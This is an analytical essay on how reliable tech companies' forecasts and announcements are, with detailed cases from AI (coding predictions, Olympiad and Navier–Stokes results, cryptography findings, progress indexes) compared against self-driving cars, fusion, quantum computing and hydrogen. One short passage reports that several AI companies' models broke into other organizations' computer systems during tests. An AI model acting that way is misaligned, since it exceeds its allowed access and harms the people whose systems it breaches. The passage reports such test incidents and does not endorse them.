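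People also disagreed about the prediction because they took it to be about jobs. Amodei had said that programmers would still have to decide what to build, how to design it and whether it was secure. If a programmer spends 30% of the working day writing code, and AI takes over 90% of that work without taking any of the programmer's time, the programmer saves 27% of the day. The prediction could therefore come true without most programmers losing their jobs.

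#### Agents and engineers

In the post where he said OpenAI knew how to build AGI, Altman also wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. Around the same time, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that AI would probably be able to work as a mid-level engineer that year.

OpenAI's figures for its own research staff are a good test of both claims, since its researchers had early access to the tools and strong reasons to use them. Agents first did more hours of work than the researchers in June 2026. By the middle of August, they were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at customer prices. This large change came about half a year after the date Altman had given. The programmer Willison (2026) also thinks that use of such tools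 rose sharply in 2026, at OpenAI and almost everywhere else.

Agents' working hours are an imperfect measure of output, because an agent can run for hours and achieve nothing. OpenAI also found that its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments than ever. But it also had more computing power, and it did not say how much of the increase was due to agents.

Zuckerberg's claim is harder to settle. An AI system that can finish many of a mid-level engineer's tasks with some help arguably does an engineer's work, but not the whole job, which includes deciding when to ask for help. Calling the claim loosely correct is therefore generous.

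#### Predictions that came true

At the event where he made his prediction about coding, Amodei also said that Anthropic's models might reach the company's third safety level "this year". A model at that level could help an unskilled person do things with biological, chemical or radiological weapons that would otherwise take a doctorate. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections it had designed for that level, though it was not certain the model needed them. The prediction was correct and fairly specific, and it got far less attention than the one about coding. Anthropic both made the prediction and judged the result, but it had little to gain by calling its own product dangerous.

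In a May 2025 conversation published as Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*, Altman guessed that 2025 would be the year of agents, 2026 the year AI made discoveries or helped people make them, and 2027 the year of useful robots. He was somewhat early about agents and right about discoveries, since AI systems solved several famous problems in mathematics in 2026. It is too early to judge his guess about robots.

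### OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI set its target for the research intern in a livestream on October 28, 2025, along with a second target of a full AI researcher by March 2028. It warned that it might be "completely wrong" about both dates. In the same broadcast it presented its new corporate structure, which made it easier to raise money (ARY News, *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman*), so investors were one of the audiences for the two dates.

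When OpenAI reported that it had met the first target, it judged itself by which tasks the system could do. In 2025, it had also said that the intern would significantly accelerate human researchers, The Decoder reported. OpenAI's evidence for that acceleration is much weaker. It wrote that AI was "meaningfully accelerating" its research, but presented this as an impression that many of its staff shared and that was consistent with the data. It also cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its figures for code and experiments.

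Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had graded itself. No outsider has graded the claim, but the details still provide some evidence. Posts had declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other staff for technical help. Attendance had fallen at several teams' help sessions, and one team had stopped holding them so that it could work on other improvements. High-level planning remained a tiny share of what the agents did. These details fit what one would expect of a capable junior assistant, so the claim seems fair.

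The next target, an AI researcher in 2028, is meant to complete larger research projects by itself, while the intern needs a person to define its tasks and often to help when it gets stuck. The claims about coding and agents give some idea of how late the researcher might be. Anthropic took up to ten and a half months to reach the 90% that Amodei had expected within six, and OpenAI's agents took about a year and a half to do what Altman had expected within a year. Both took about 1.5 to 1.75 times as long as predicted. If the AI researcher is late by the same proportion, it will arrive between mid-2029 and January 2030.

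But delays may not grow with lead time, and they did not for the software products that Bayus, Jain and Rao studied. The researcher will arrive around September 2028 if OpenAI is simply half a year late, or on time if the intern is the better guide. Three cases are too few to choose between these methods, whose dates span nearly two years.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

Critics of the AI companies have made mistakes as well. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that a system trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object on it. Within a year, GPT-4 answered a question about this correctly. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers expected AI to be able to write simple Python programs by about 2025, but it could probably do so already.

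LeCun's more recent prediction is harder to test, and it shows that a vague prediction of failure is as easy to defend as a vague prediction of success. According to Fortune, he said at Davos in January 2026 that training language models, or training on text alone, would never lead to human-level intelligence. Because the prediction has no deadline, the passage of time can't prove him wrong. He could also defend it if human-level AI did arrive, because developers now train their systems on images and feedback from tasks as well as text.

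Hassabis may have been too cautious himself. At the same Davos meeting he estimated five to ten years, and nine months later he estimated two to three. If the second estimate is right, the first was at least a year too long.

### A forecast that can be scored both ways

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. That date has now almost arrived. Anthropic's definition of powerful AI, which Amodei published in 2024 and repeated in January 2026, is one of the most detailed from any AI company, but each part of it leaves room for argument about whether a system qualifies.

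| Part of the definition | A generous judge in December 2026 | A demanding judge |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields | AI has proved theorems that defeated mathematicians for decades | The definition also asks for extremely good novels |
| Does anything a remote worker can do, better than the best people | Astra works across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs | Using the same programs as an expert is not the same as outperforming one |
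| Works alone for hours, days or weeks | OpenAI's agents complete some tasks that would take a person days | People stepped in during most of the successful tasks of four to eight hours |

The demanding judge has the better case, because the definition requires all of these things at once, at the level of the world's most capable humans. The companies' unreleased models may come closer than the public ones, but outsiders can't check them. Unless something changes by early spring, the demanding judge should count the forecast as a miss, but someone who cares mainly about mathematics and programming could reasonably call it one of the best forecasts of 2025.

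Anthropic also made a bolder forecast in writing than its chief executive did in person. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations that same month, Amodei said AI as intelligent as Nobel laureates was two, three or "maybe four" years away, which means any time from March 2027 to March 2029. He put his confidence at 70 or 80 percent and said that people might spend the next ten years laughing at him. The company's advice to the government gave an earlier and much narrower period.

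## AI results that several companies reached at once

A mathematical proof is easier to verify than a claim that AGI has arrived, which people can dispute for years. In 2025 and 2026, rival AI companies several times announced the same kind of demonstration within days or months of one another. These clusters are much better evidence than matching target dates, but forecasters still have to ask whether the second company reached its result independently.

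### Multiple discovery

Sociologists call it multiple discovery when people working separately make the same discovery at about the same time. On February 14, 1876, for example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). They argued that an invention becomes hard to avoid once its ingredients are common and enough capable people are working on it. Bell and Gray could both draw on decades of work on the telegraph.

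In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), Robert Merton thought that many discoveries with one known discoverer would have had several if the others had not stopped work when they saw the result in print. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiple discoveries. Two people or teams made 179 of them, three made 51, and four or more made 34.

The historian Derek de Solla Price pointed out in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that chance alone would produce a similar pattern. If 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random, about 184 apples will have two hands on them and 61 will have three. Those numbers are close to Merton's, so a coincidence between two teams does not need a special explanation, as long as enough teams are working on the same problems.

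The same mathematics, known as the Poisson distribution, tells a forecaster what to learn from a second success. Suppose many teams each have a small, independent chance of reaching a result within a year:

| Successes expected in a year | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least two | Chance of a second, given a first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1 | 63% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 95% | 80% | 84% |

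One confirmed success proves that the result is possible. A second suggests that it has become easy enough for more teams to follow soon. If a forecaster who has heard of one success thinks the first two rows are equally likely, a second success raises the probability of the "1" row from 50% to about 90%. This calculation assumes that neither team helped the other, even by accident.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

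The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's problems, the minimum for a gold medal. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score. Both systems solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, which was the hardest for the students.

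Both systems worked in ordinary language and within the students' time limits. A year earlier, Google's system had scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language for it, and it took up to three days on some of them.

The Olympiad's own coordinators, who grade the students, also graded Google's answers. OpenAI asked three former medalists to grade its model's answers, then published the answers. The official grading was more independent, but Olympiad solutions are short enough that any good mathematician could check OpenAI's too.

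The teams worked separately and kept their models secret, but by 2025 every leading company knew how to train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The two gold scores therefore fit Ogburn and Thomas's explanation well. That the scores matched adds little further evidence, because two systems of similar ability will tend to fail on the same hard problem.

The matching dates are even weaker evidence, because the contest takes place once a year. If two companies each become good enough at a random time in the year before the contest, they do so four months apart on average, but both announce it in July. Google waited for the organizers to confirm its score before announcing it, so the two-day gap doesn't show which company was ahead.

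In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their AI had earned perfect scores at a top maths contest, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 students earned perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*.

By then, DeepSeek had released a model that reached the gold level on the 2025 problems, along with a paper explaining how the company trained it. Both came out in November 2025, so Huawei and Xiaohongshu knew that a high score was possible and could read about one way to get it. Their results are therefore weak evidence of a new breakthrough. The year between the first gold-level scores and these two companies' perfect scores is good evidence of how quickly an ability spreads.

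### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could prove either that smooth three-dimensional flows always stay smooth or that some of them break down. Under the institute's official problem statement, the breakdown can be caused by a smooth outside force.

OpenAI published a proof of this kind on September 8, 2026. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. On November 20, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a proof, made with extensive AI help, that a flow can break down without any outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Terence Tao described both results in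 *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026). The November result is stronger than OpenAI's because a force of zero is also a smooth force.

Computers can check every step of all three proofs, but people still have to make sure that the computer is checking the right theorem. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a blog on the mathematics of security, warned in July that such proofs are very sensitive to how the theorem is formulated, and that confirming the formulation is right often takes human experts. The risk is smaller for a famous problem with an official statement that mathematicians have studied for 26 years.

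It is much harder to establish whether the teams were independent. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before OpenAI's announcement, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model. KDnuggets also covered the dispute in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026).

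Even a rumor can help a rival. A company that hears someone has nearly solved a problem knows the problem is worth a lot of computing power. If it also hears that the answer is "breakdown", it can stop trying to prove the opposite. Hearing which method works would help most, because the company could set thousands of agents to work on it at once.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much this matters to a forecaster who wants to know whether problems like this have become easy for the best AI systems. Suppose a second company working alone would have a 40% chance of succeeding if such problems have become easy and a 5% chance if they have not. With a hint about the method, its chances would be 80% if they have become easy and 50% if they have not.

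| Chance that the company had a hint | Chance of success if such problems are easy | Chance of success if they are hard | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| 10% | 44% | 9.5% | 4.6 |
| 50% | 60% | 27.5% | 2.2 |
| 100% | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |

A 10% chance of a hint cuts the likelihood ratio by almost half, because a company would rarely solve a hard problem without help. If the problem is hard, a hint is therefore the most likely explanation for the company's success. Reasonable doubt about who is right about the credit is enough to make the second success much less informative, so a forecaster doesn't need to settle that dispute.

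Information could also have traveled the other way. By November, Buckmaster and Alpöge could read OpenAI's published proof, although Buckmaster says they had begun their own work before it appeared. The two announcements are conclusive evidence that AI can help solve a problem this hard, but they are far from independent evidence of how hard it was.

### The cryptography announcement

Outsiders cannot see the results in the cryptography cluster. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to withstand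 quantum computers.

The companies named no algorithm and are keeping their methods and the exact discovery dates secret. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the public has no demonstration to check.

Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. It also described a better attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result threatened systems in use. Cryptography Engineering explained that the HAWK attack was easy to check because Anthropic could share the code and let anyone confirm that it recovered keys from a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result was a subtler speedup that takes a careful proof to confirm.

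The best check on the December discoveries has come from governments. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency has its own experts and doesn't sell AI models. But its confirmation is not wholly independent, because its information came from the companies through the US government.

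Both companies also moved up the switch of their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, from several years away to the first half of 2027. This is some evidence that the discovery is real, because replacing cryptography in a hurry is expensive and a company that had made the discovery up would gain little from it. The evidence would be stronger if they had not already planned to switch, since they are only paying to do it sooner. Outsiders will be able to check whether the companies meet part of this deadline, because anyone can see which encryption methods a company's public websites accept.

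CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) took the companies' statement as a strong sign that no sudden collapse of cryptography was coming. The American government had been less clear. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) recounts that on December 2 the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while a statement it made the same day with two other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements can be true, because secrets that must last for decades may already be at risk from someone who records encrypted messages now and decodes them later.

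It is hard to say how independent the two discoveries were. "Separately" suggests that neither company gave the other its method. But every competitor already had a useful hint from Anthropic's July post that AI models could find new weaknesses in cryptography. The companies have not said whether they found the same weakness. Without the dates, outsiders also cannot rule out that one company's report led officials to ask the other to look.

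*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes statements that officials and two companies coordinated after conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. The companies had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". Because they chose the announcement date together, the shared date is not evidence that they made their discoveries at the same time.

The companies seem to expect more discoveries of this kind. They noted that laboratories outside the United States also do research, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is essentially Merton's argument. If it is right, keeping the methods secret will give defenders some time, though nobody can say how much.

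### How competition sets release dates

A company can hold a finished result for months and then publish it within a day of a rival's. Suppose one company reaches a result in January and saves it for a product launch in the summer. A competitor reaches the same result in May and announces it on June 3. The first company no longer has a reason to wait, so it publishes on June 4. To outsiders, the companies look one day apart, although one was four months ahead. An announcement date shows only that a company had its result by then.

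Two publications in late 2026 show how long companies can hold results before publishing them. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's record of how well its models predict text, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Twelve days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that he was "responding in kind" with Anthropic's own record. Both companies had been collecting these measurements for years, and Anthropic published its record when it did because OpenAI had just done so. A discussion about shared safety limits prompted the releases, and Pachocki acknowledged that publishing would help competitors see where OpenAI stood.

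Two companies can launch products on the same day by chance, so a shared date may be weaker evidence of rivalry than it appears. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, according to a list kept by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. The list has nine release days for OpenAI and ten for Anthropic in the year to mid-August 2026. If both companies had picked their days at random from about 250 working days, the chance of at least one shared day would have been about 30%.

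The launches of early September 2026 are harder to explain by chance. *AI Watch* (The CODEW, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all released models within 72 hours. If companies launched at random at the rates in Epoch AI's list, these four would launch that close together in no more than about 3% of years. This is only weak evidence against chance, because nobody chose these companies or this period in advance. The timing could also be partly seasonal, since many companies launch products after the summer.

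OpenAI and Anthropic had another reason to compete for attention that week. Both were preparing to go public in what could be the largest initial public offerings ever, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Neither would want the other to look ahead for even a few weeks.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during tests. According to the newspaper, OpenAI conceded that it could have reacted sooner to its own incident. Such admissions are more believable than boasts because they invite lawsuits and regulation, although the model of clustered bad news suggests that the first admission made the others easier.

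### Whether measured progress sped up

If a cluster of results reflects a general advance in AI, measures of progress should show it too. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score for each model. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. It fitted this trend to data from September 1, 2026, so forecasters can compare the trend with later results.

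| Cluster | Leading model released soon before or after | Its score | Trend at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold scores, July 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5, August 2025 | 150 | 150 |
| First Navier–Stokes proof, September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 166 | 165 |
| Second Navier–Stokes proof and cryptography, November and December 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 174 | 168 |

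The Olympiad scores came in the middle of a fast but steady climb that had begun ten months before. Astra's score, reported in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, was also close to the trend. Claude Fable 5.2's score, reported in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), is at the very top of the range in which Epoch AI expected 90% of new leading models to fall.

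The November score may exaggerate the jump, because Epoch AI's scores for old models change over time. Lee put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but by October its score was 166, the same as that of Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the whole scale had moved up by two points, a third of the gap between Fable 5.2 and the trend would disappear. A high score also doesn't mean that a model can replace a worker. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of the top two models on the index met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

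Progress is also uneven across subjects. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematical part of the index but scored only 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. A forecaster who judged AI in general by the Navier–Stokes proof would have relied on Astra's best subject. Epoch AI had earlier found that progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. It did not speed up on the fourth, which allows a model only five attempts at each programming problem and no outside tools.

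The index helps explain why AI companies reach results at about the same time. When Lee wrote, Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1, which is about seven weeks of progress at 14 points a year. If models can solve a problem once they reach a certain score, the second company should often solve it within a couple of months of the first, even if neither copies the other.

But the companies sped up at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a comment thread that continued into late 2026, separates the index by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both jumps came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, the apparent second acceleration of the whole industry was partly Anthropic catching up.

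Another measure, pretraining loss, seems to show a much more dramatic change. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, analyzed the losses OpenAI had published for 13 models. OpenAI had tested every model on the same sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

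The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between when it predicts the next piece of text. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before February 2026 and 14% a year afterward.

The timing fits the later clusters of Navier–Stokes and cryptography results, which came in the months after the loss began to fall faster, but not the Olympiad scores, which came while the loss was barely changing. The loss does not measure anything a model learns after pretraining, including through reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the index. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late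 2025 came almost entirely after pretraining.

Part of the acceleration in 2026 may also be OpenAI catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If the loss had fallen at METR's two rates from late 2022 to late 2026, the total drop would be about 0.19, or an average of 0.05 a year, which is about twice the slow rate but only a third of the fast one. The measurements are also uncertain because OpenAI's sample of code was small. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve may be an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

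METR has since tried to explain why OpenAI's loss broke its trend when the capability indexes did not. In a December 5 research note, it suggested that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR presented this as a hypothesis and said it had reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

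Comparing companies is harder still, because they use different test data and split text into different units. The loss of Anthropic's models has also fallen over time, but it is not on the same scale as other companies' figures. Outsiders with special access can see more than they can publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative.

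The next few models should help to tell whether the acceleration will last. If gw is right, OpenAI will run out of stored-up improvements and its models' loss will fall more slowly in 2027. If AI systems are now speeding up the research, the loss should keep falling at roughly the 2026 rate, and the loss of other companies' models should start falling faster too.

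## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In all these industries, companies were most reliable when they described something that already existed and least reliable when they predicted the year that something nobody had built would arrive.

| Case | Kind of statement | Time to the promised date | Who could check it | Penalty for being wrong | Likely causes of the cluster | Outcome by December 2026 |
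|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-computer software, 1985–1995 | Preannouncements | Usually months | Any customer, on the release date | Lost sales, lower share price | Replies to rivals, efforts to keep customers | 3.5 months late on average |
| Driverless cars, 2015–2018 | Dated targets | One to five years | Anyone, if the company had defined the product | Some embarrassment | Better machine vision, competition, perhaps herding | None of nine promises kept on time; Waymo operates in 14 cities |
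| Fusion power | Dated targets | Two to 15 years | Anyone, once a plant runs; few people before | Trouble raising money | Investors' deadlines, better magnets, optimistic founders | No electricity sold; most dates still ahead |
| Quantum computing | Roadmaps and some demonstrations | One to eight years | Specialists; DARPA's experts for some companies | Damage to a technical reputation | Better error correction, competition, round numbers | Main targets still ahead; some steps missed or redefined |
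| AI leaders' forecasts | Dated targets and aspirations | Months to ten years | Often only the company | Ridicule | Reasoning models, investors, journalists asking everyone the same question | AGI dates disputed or still ahead; five of nine narrower claims true on time |
| AI results | Demonstrations | None | Mathematicians and proof-checking software; governments for the cryptography | Quick public correction | Shared methods, competition over release dates, possible hints | Results stand; some may not be independent |

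Claims that outsiders could check quickly tended to hold up, except in software. Nearly half of the software products missed their dates by more than three months, even though any customer could see that a program was late. Quick checks discourage false claims about the present more than they discourage unreliable promises, because a team that has underestimated its work will be late even if it knows customers will notice.

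The penalties for missing a date also varied. Hendricks and Singhal had measured how share prices fall when companies admit to delays. According to Georgia Tech, they later found that late products also reduce profits, whatever the stage of development at which the delay arose. But a fusion start-up without sales has no profits to lose, and an executive who is wrong about when AGI will arrive has not delayed any customer's order.

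Business partners may be better at holding a company to a date. Wu and colleagues found weak evidence that products were less late when partners could punish the company, for example by ending the relationship. Among the companies with distant targets, Helion comes closest to having such a partner in Microsoft, though the penalty in their contract is not public.

### Demonstrations and dates

Among the clusters of demonstrations, only Microsoft's claim to have made topological qubits is in serious dispute, though outsiders still cannot examine the cryptographic weaknesses. Among the clusters of dated targets, only the one for self-driving cars has passed all its deadlines. Four companies promised the cars for 2021, and all four missed the date.

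Comparing demonstrations with dated targets is unfair to the targets, because a company announces a demonstration only after it has succeeded. If ten teams try to solve a problem and two succeed, the public sees only the two successes. If all ten had promised a solution by a certain date, the public would also have seen eight failures. A fair comparison would count every attempt, but companies rarely publish their failures.

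Demonstrations also varied in how well they predicted what came next. Toyota's car drove itself on a freeway for ten minutes in 2015, but the system Toyota sold six years later still needed a driver to watch the road. But AI systems went from a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad to a Millennium Prize problem in under 14 months. How reliable the final product must be may matter more than how impressive the demonstration is, because a driverless taxi has to be safe on almost every trip, while a proof only has to be right once.

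The date that companies agreed on has been roughly right only once, for driverless taxis. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020, so a forecaster who expected some driverless taxis in 2021 came closer than the experts who had expected to wait decades. But Waymo was not one of the companies that had chosen 2021, and those companies delivered nothing like what they had described. The one success could also be luck. The quantum targets for 2029 and the fusion targets for the 2030s will provide two more tests.

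### The cases people remember

Famous cases are a biased sample, because few people remember the times when several companies promised a slightly better product and delivered it. People still talk about the driverless cars promised for 2021 because so many companies were so wrong, and about the Navier–Stokes proofs because they were so surprising.

The cases people remember can overstate how often announcement clusters turn out wrong. Suppose, for example, that 70 of 100 clusters turn out roughly right and 30 turn out badly wrong. If people remember one in ten of the first group and half of the second, they will remember 7 successes and 15 failures, which is a failure rate of 68% instead of the true 30%.

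One remedy is to count every announcement in an industry. *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, by Odenweller and Ueckerdt (*Nature Energy*, 2025), came close to doing this for green hydrogen, which companies make by splitting water with renewable electricity. It tracked what happened to 190 projects that companies had planned to open in 2023, using the 2021, 2022 and 2023 editions of an International Energy Agency database. Each project kept the same reference number in every edition, so it could be followed from one to the next.

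The 2021 edition listed 4.3 gigawatts of new capacity for 2023, measured by the electricity the plants could use. The 2022 edition listed 2.6 gigawatts for the same year, and even the October 2023 edition listed 1.0 gigawatt. Only 0.3 gigawatts opened in 2023, or 7% of the 2021 edition's figure. The result for 2022 was 6%.

When projects are tracked individually, the share that opened on time is even lower than 7%. Almost none of the capacity that the 2021 edition listed for 2023 opened on time. 86% was late and 14% had disappeared from the database. Most of the capacity that did open must therefore have come from projects added later or delayed from earlier years. Of the capacity on the 2022 list, which was due only a year later, 3% opened on time.

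These figures have some limits. The researchers did not search for plants missing from the database, and a project can disappear from it without being canceled. The pandemic, high electricity prices and rising interest rates may also have made 2022 and 2023 unusually bad years.

While companies were missing these dates, the capacity they planned to have by 2030 grew from 161 to 422 gigawatts across the three editions, although 97% of it was still a concept or under study. Odenweller and Ueckerdt estimated that building all of it without a carbon price would take about $1.3 trillion in subsidies, far more than governments had announced. They suggest that companies may announce projects to attract attention or subsidies. A growing number of announcements therefore doesn't prove that companies carried out the earlier ones.

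Late projects also do not mean that an industry is dying. *Hydrogen investment projected to hit a bureaucratic cap on growth* (McDonnell, 2026) reported that global investment in low-carbon hydrogen, a broader category, would reach a new high in 2026.

Counting every project removes the bias toward famous projects, but the choice of industry can still bias a forecast. Odenweller and Ueckerdt note that carbon capture has had similarly high failure rates to hydrogen, while solar and wind power have not. Solar panels and wind turbines are modular, so companies can make many copies of the same design and improve it as they go. A forecaster who had studied solar power instead of hydrogen would probably trust company announcements more.

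#### From hydrogen plants to research goals

Companies announce green hydrogen plants, like many of the other promised technologies, before they have the money and often before they have customers. In one way the plants should be easier to deliver, because engineers already know how to split water with electricity. The main obstacles were high costs, a lack of buyers and slow government support. A company with a research goal can face all of these and also discover that its method does not work.

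In other ways, a research goal is easier to meet than a promise to build a hydrogen plant. The plant needs a site and heavy equipment, and a rival's plant does not fulfill the promise. For a forecaster who wants to know when AGI will arrive, one success by any company would be enough.

The 7% figure is therefore most useful for judging promises to build something large at a specific site, such as Helion's first power plant or an AI company's new data center. It is a poor guide to when an AI model will gain a given ability.

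### Testing the four explanations

A cluster may reflect a shared advance, herding, a need to impress investors or an attempt to deter rivals. These explanations predict different things that outsiders can observe:

| What to check | Shared advance | Herding | Impressing investors | Deterring rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who moved first? | Several companies, soon after a technical result | A prominent company, then its followers | Companies that need money | A company with a market to protect or win |
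| Do technical routes differ? | Dates match mainly where routes use the same advance | Dates match even across different routes | Dates match investors' deadlines across different routes | Dates respond to rivals, whatever the route |
| Are laggards as bold as leaders? | No | Yes | Yes, if they need money | Only if rivals would believe them |
| Do statements coincide with fundraising? | Only by chance | Only by chance | Yes | Only by chance |
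| Do definitions change? | Sometimes, for technical reasons | Often, as the date approaches | Often, while the year stays the same | The plan may fade once rivals give up |
| Do spending and hiring follow? | Yes | Yes, if followers believe the leader | As far as the money lasts | Only as much as the bluff needs |

The order of announcements is easy to check but can mislead, because a company may have planned its announcement long before a rival spoke. The order is more informative when the second company doesn't follow through. According to Wu and colleagues, when Airbus announced a 555-seat jet, Boeing replied with a longer version of its 747. Boeing then dropped that plan in favor of a smaller, faster plane, and by 2004 it had put that one on hold too. Boeing's announcement therefore looks more like a reply to Airbus than the result of an advance the two companies shared.

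In both fusion and quantum computing, companies with very different machines name similar years, which is evidence against a purely technical explanation for the agreement. Similar dates from AI companies are weaker evidence against it, because the leading companies all train language models in similar ways, so their engineers could reach the same date without copying each other.

In the model in Bao's *Vaporware* (2008), vaporware pays only for a firm with a sufficiently low market share, although economists have usually thought of it as a tactic for dominant firms. A firm with few customers has less to lose when buyers put off buying its current product.

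In driverless cars, Google became vaguer about its dates while carmakers that had started later became bolder about theirs. In fusion, Commonwealth Fusion Systems has published more of its physics than Helion but gives a later date for its power plant. A fusion start-up with ten employees named 2032. These examples suggest that outsiders should not judge a company's progress by how bold its date is, but they are too few to show that companies that are behind usually give bolder dates.

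**Fundraising.** In July 2026, General Fusion became the first fusion company to list its shares on a stock exchange, according to Physics World. It raised $150 million, which it expected to spend on an experimental program due to finish in 2028. Giving a date while raising money is weak evidence that investors influenced the date, because a company that spends half of every year raising money will make about half of its announcements during those months by chance. The evidence would be stronger if the company's dates moved earlier before each funding round and later afterward.

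**Changes in definition.** IBM's redesign of Kookaburra shows that a company may change a target for good technical reasons. A forecaster should ask whether the new target is easier and whether the company admitted the change. A word such as "available" can be unclear even when the plan stays the same. Compton reported in early September 2026 that Waymo had reached 14 cities, but in San Diego and Tampa it was still admitting riders gradually. From October 14, anyone in those two cities could download the app and hail a ride, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

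**Spending and hiring.** The hydrogen study gives the best evidence on this test because it separates out projects with a final investment decision, meaning that companies had committed to pay for construction. Of the capacity on the 2022 list that had reached this point or was already under construction, 8% opened on time in 2023, compared with none of the rest. Committing money was thus a good sign that a project was serious, but even these projects were nearly always late.

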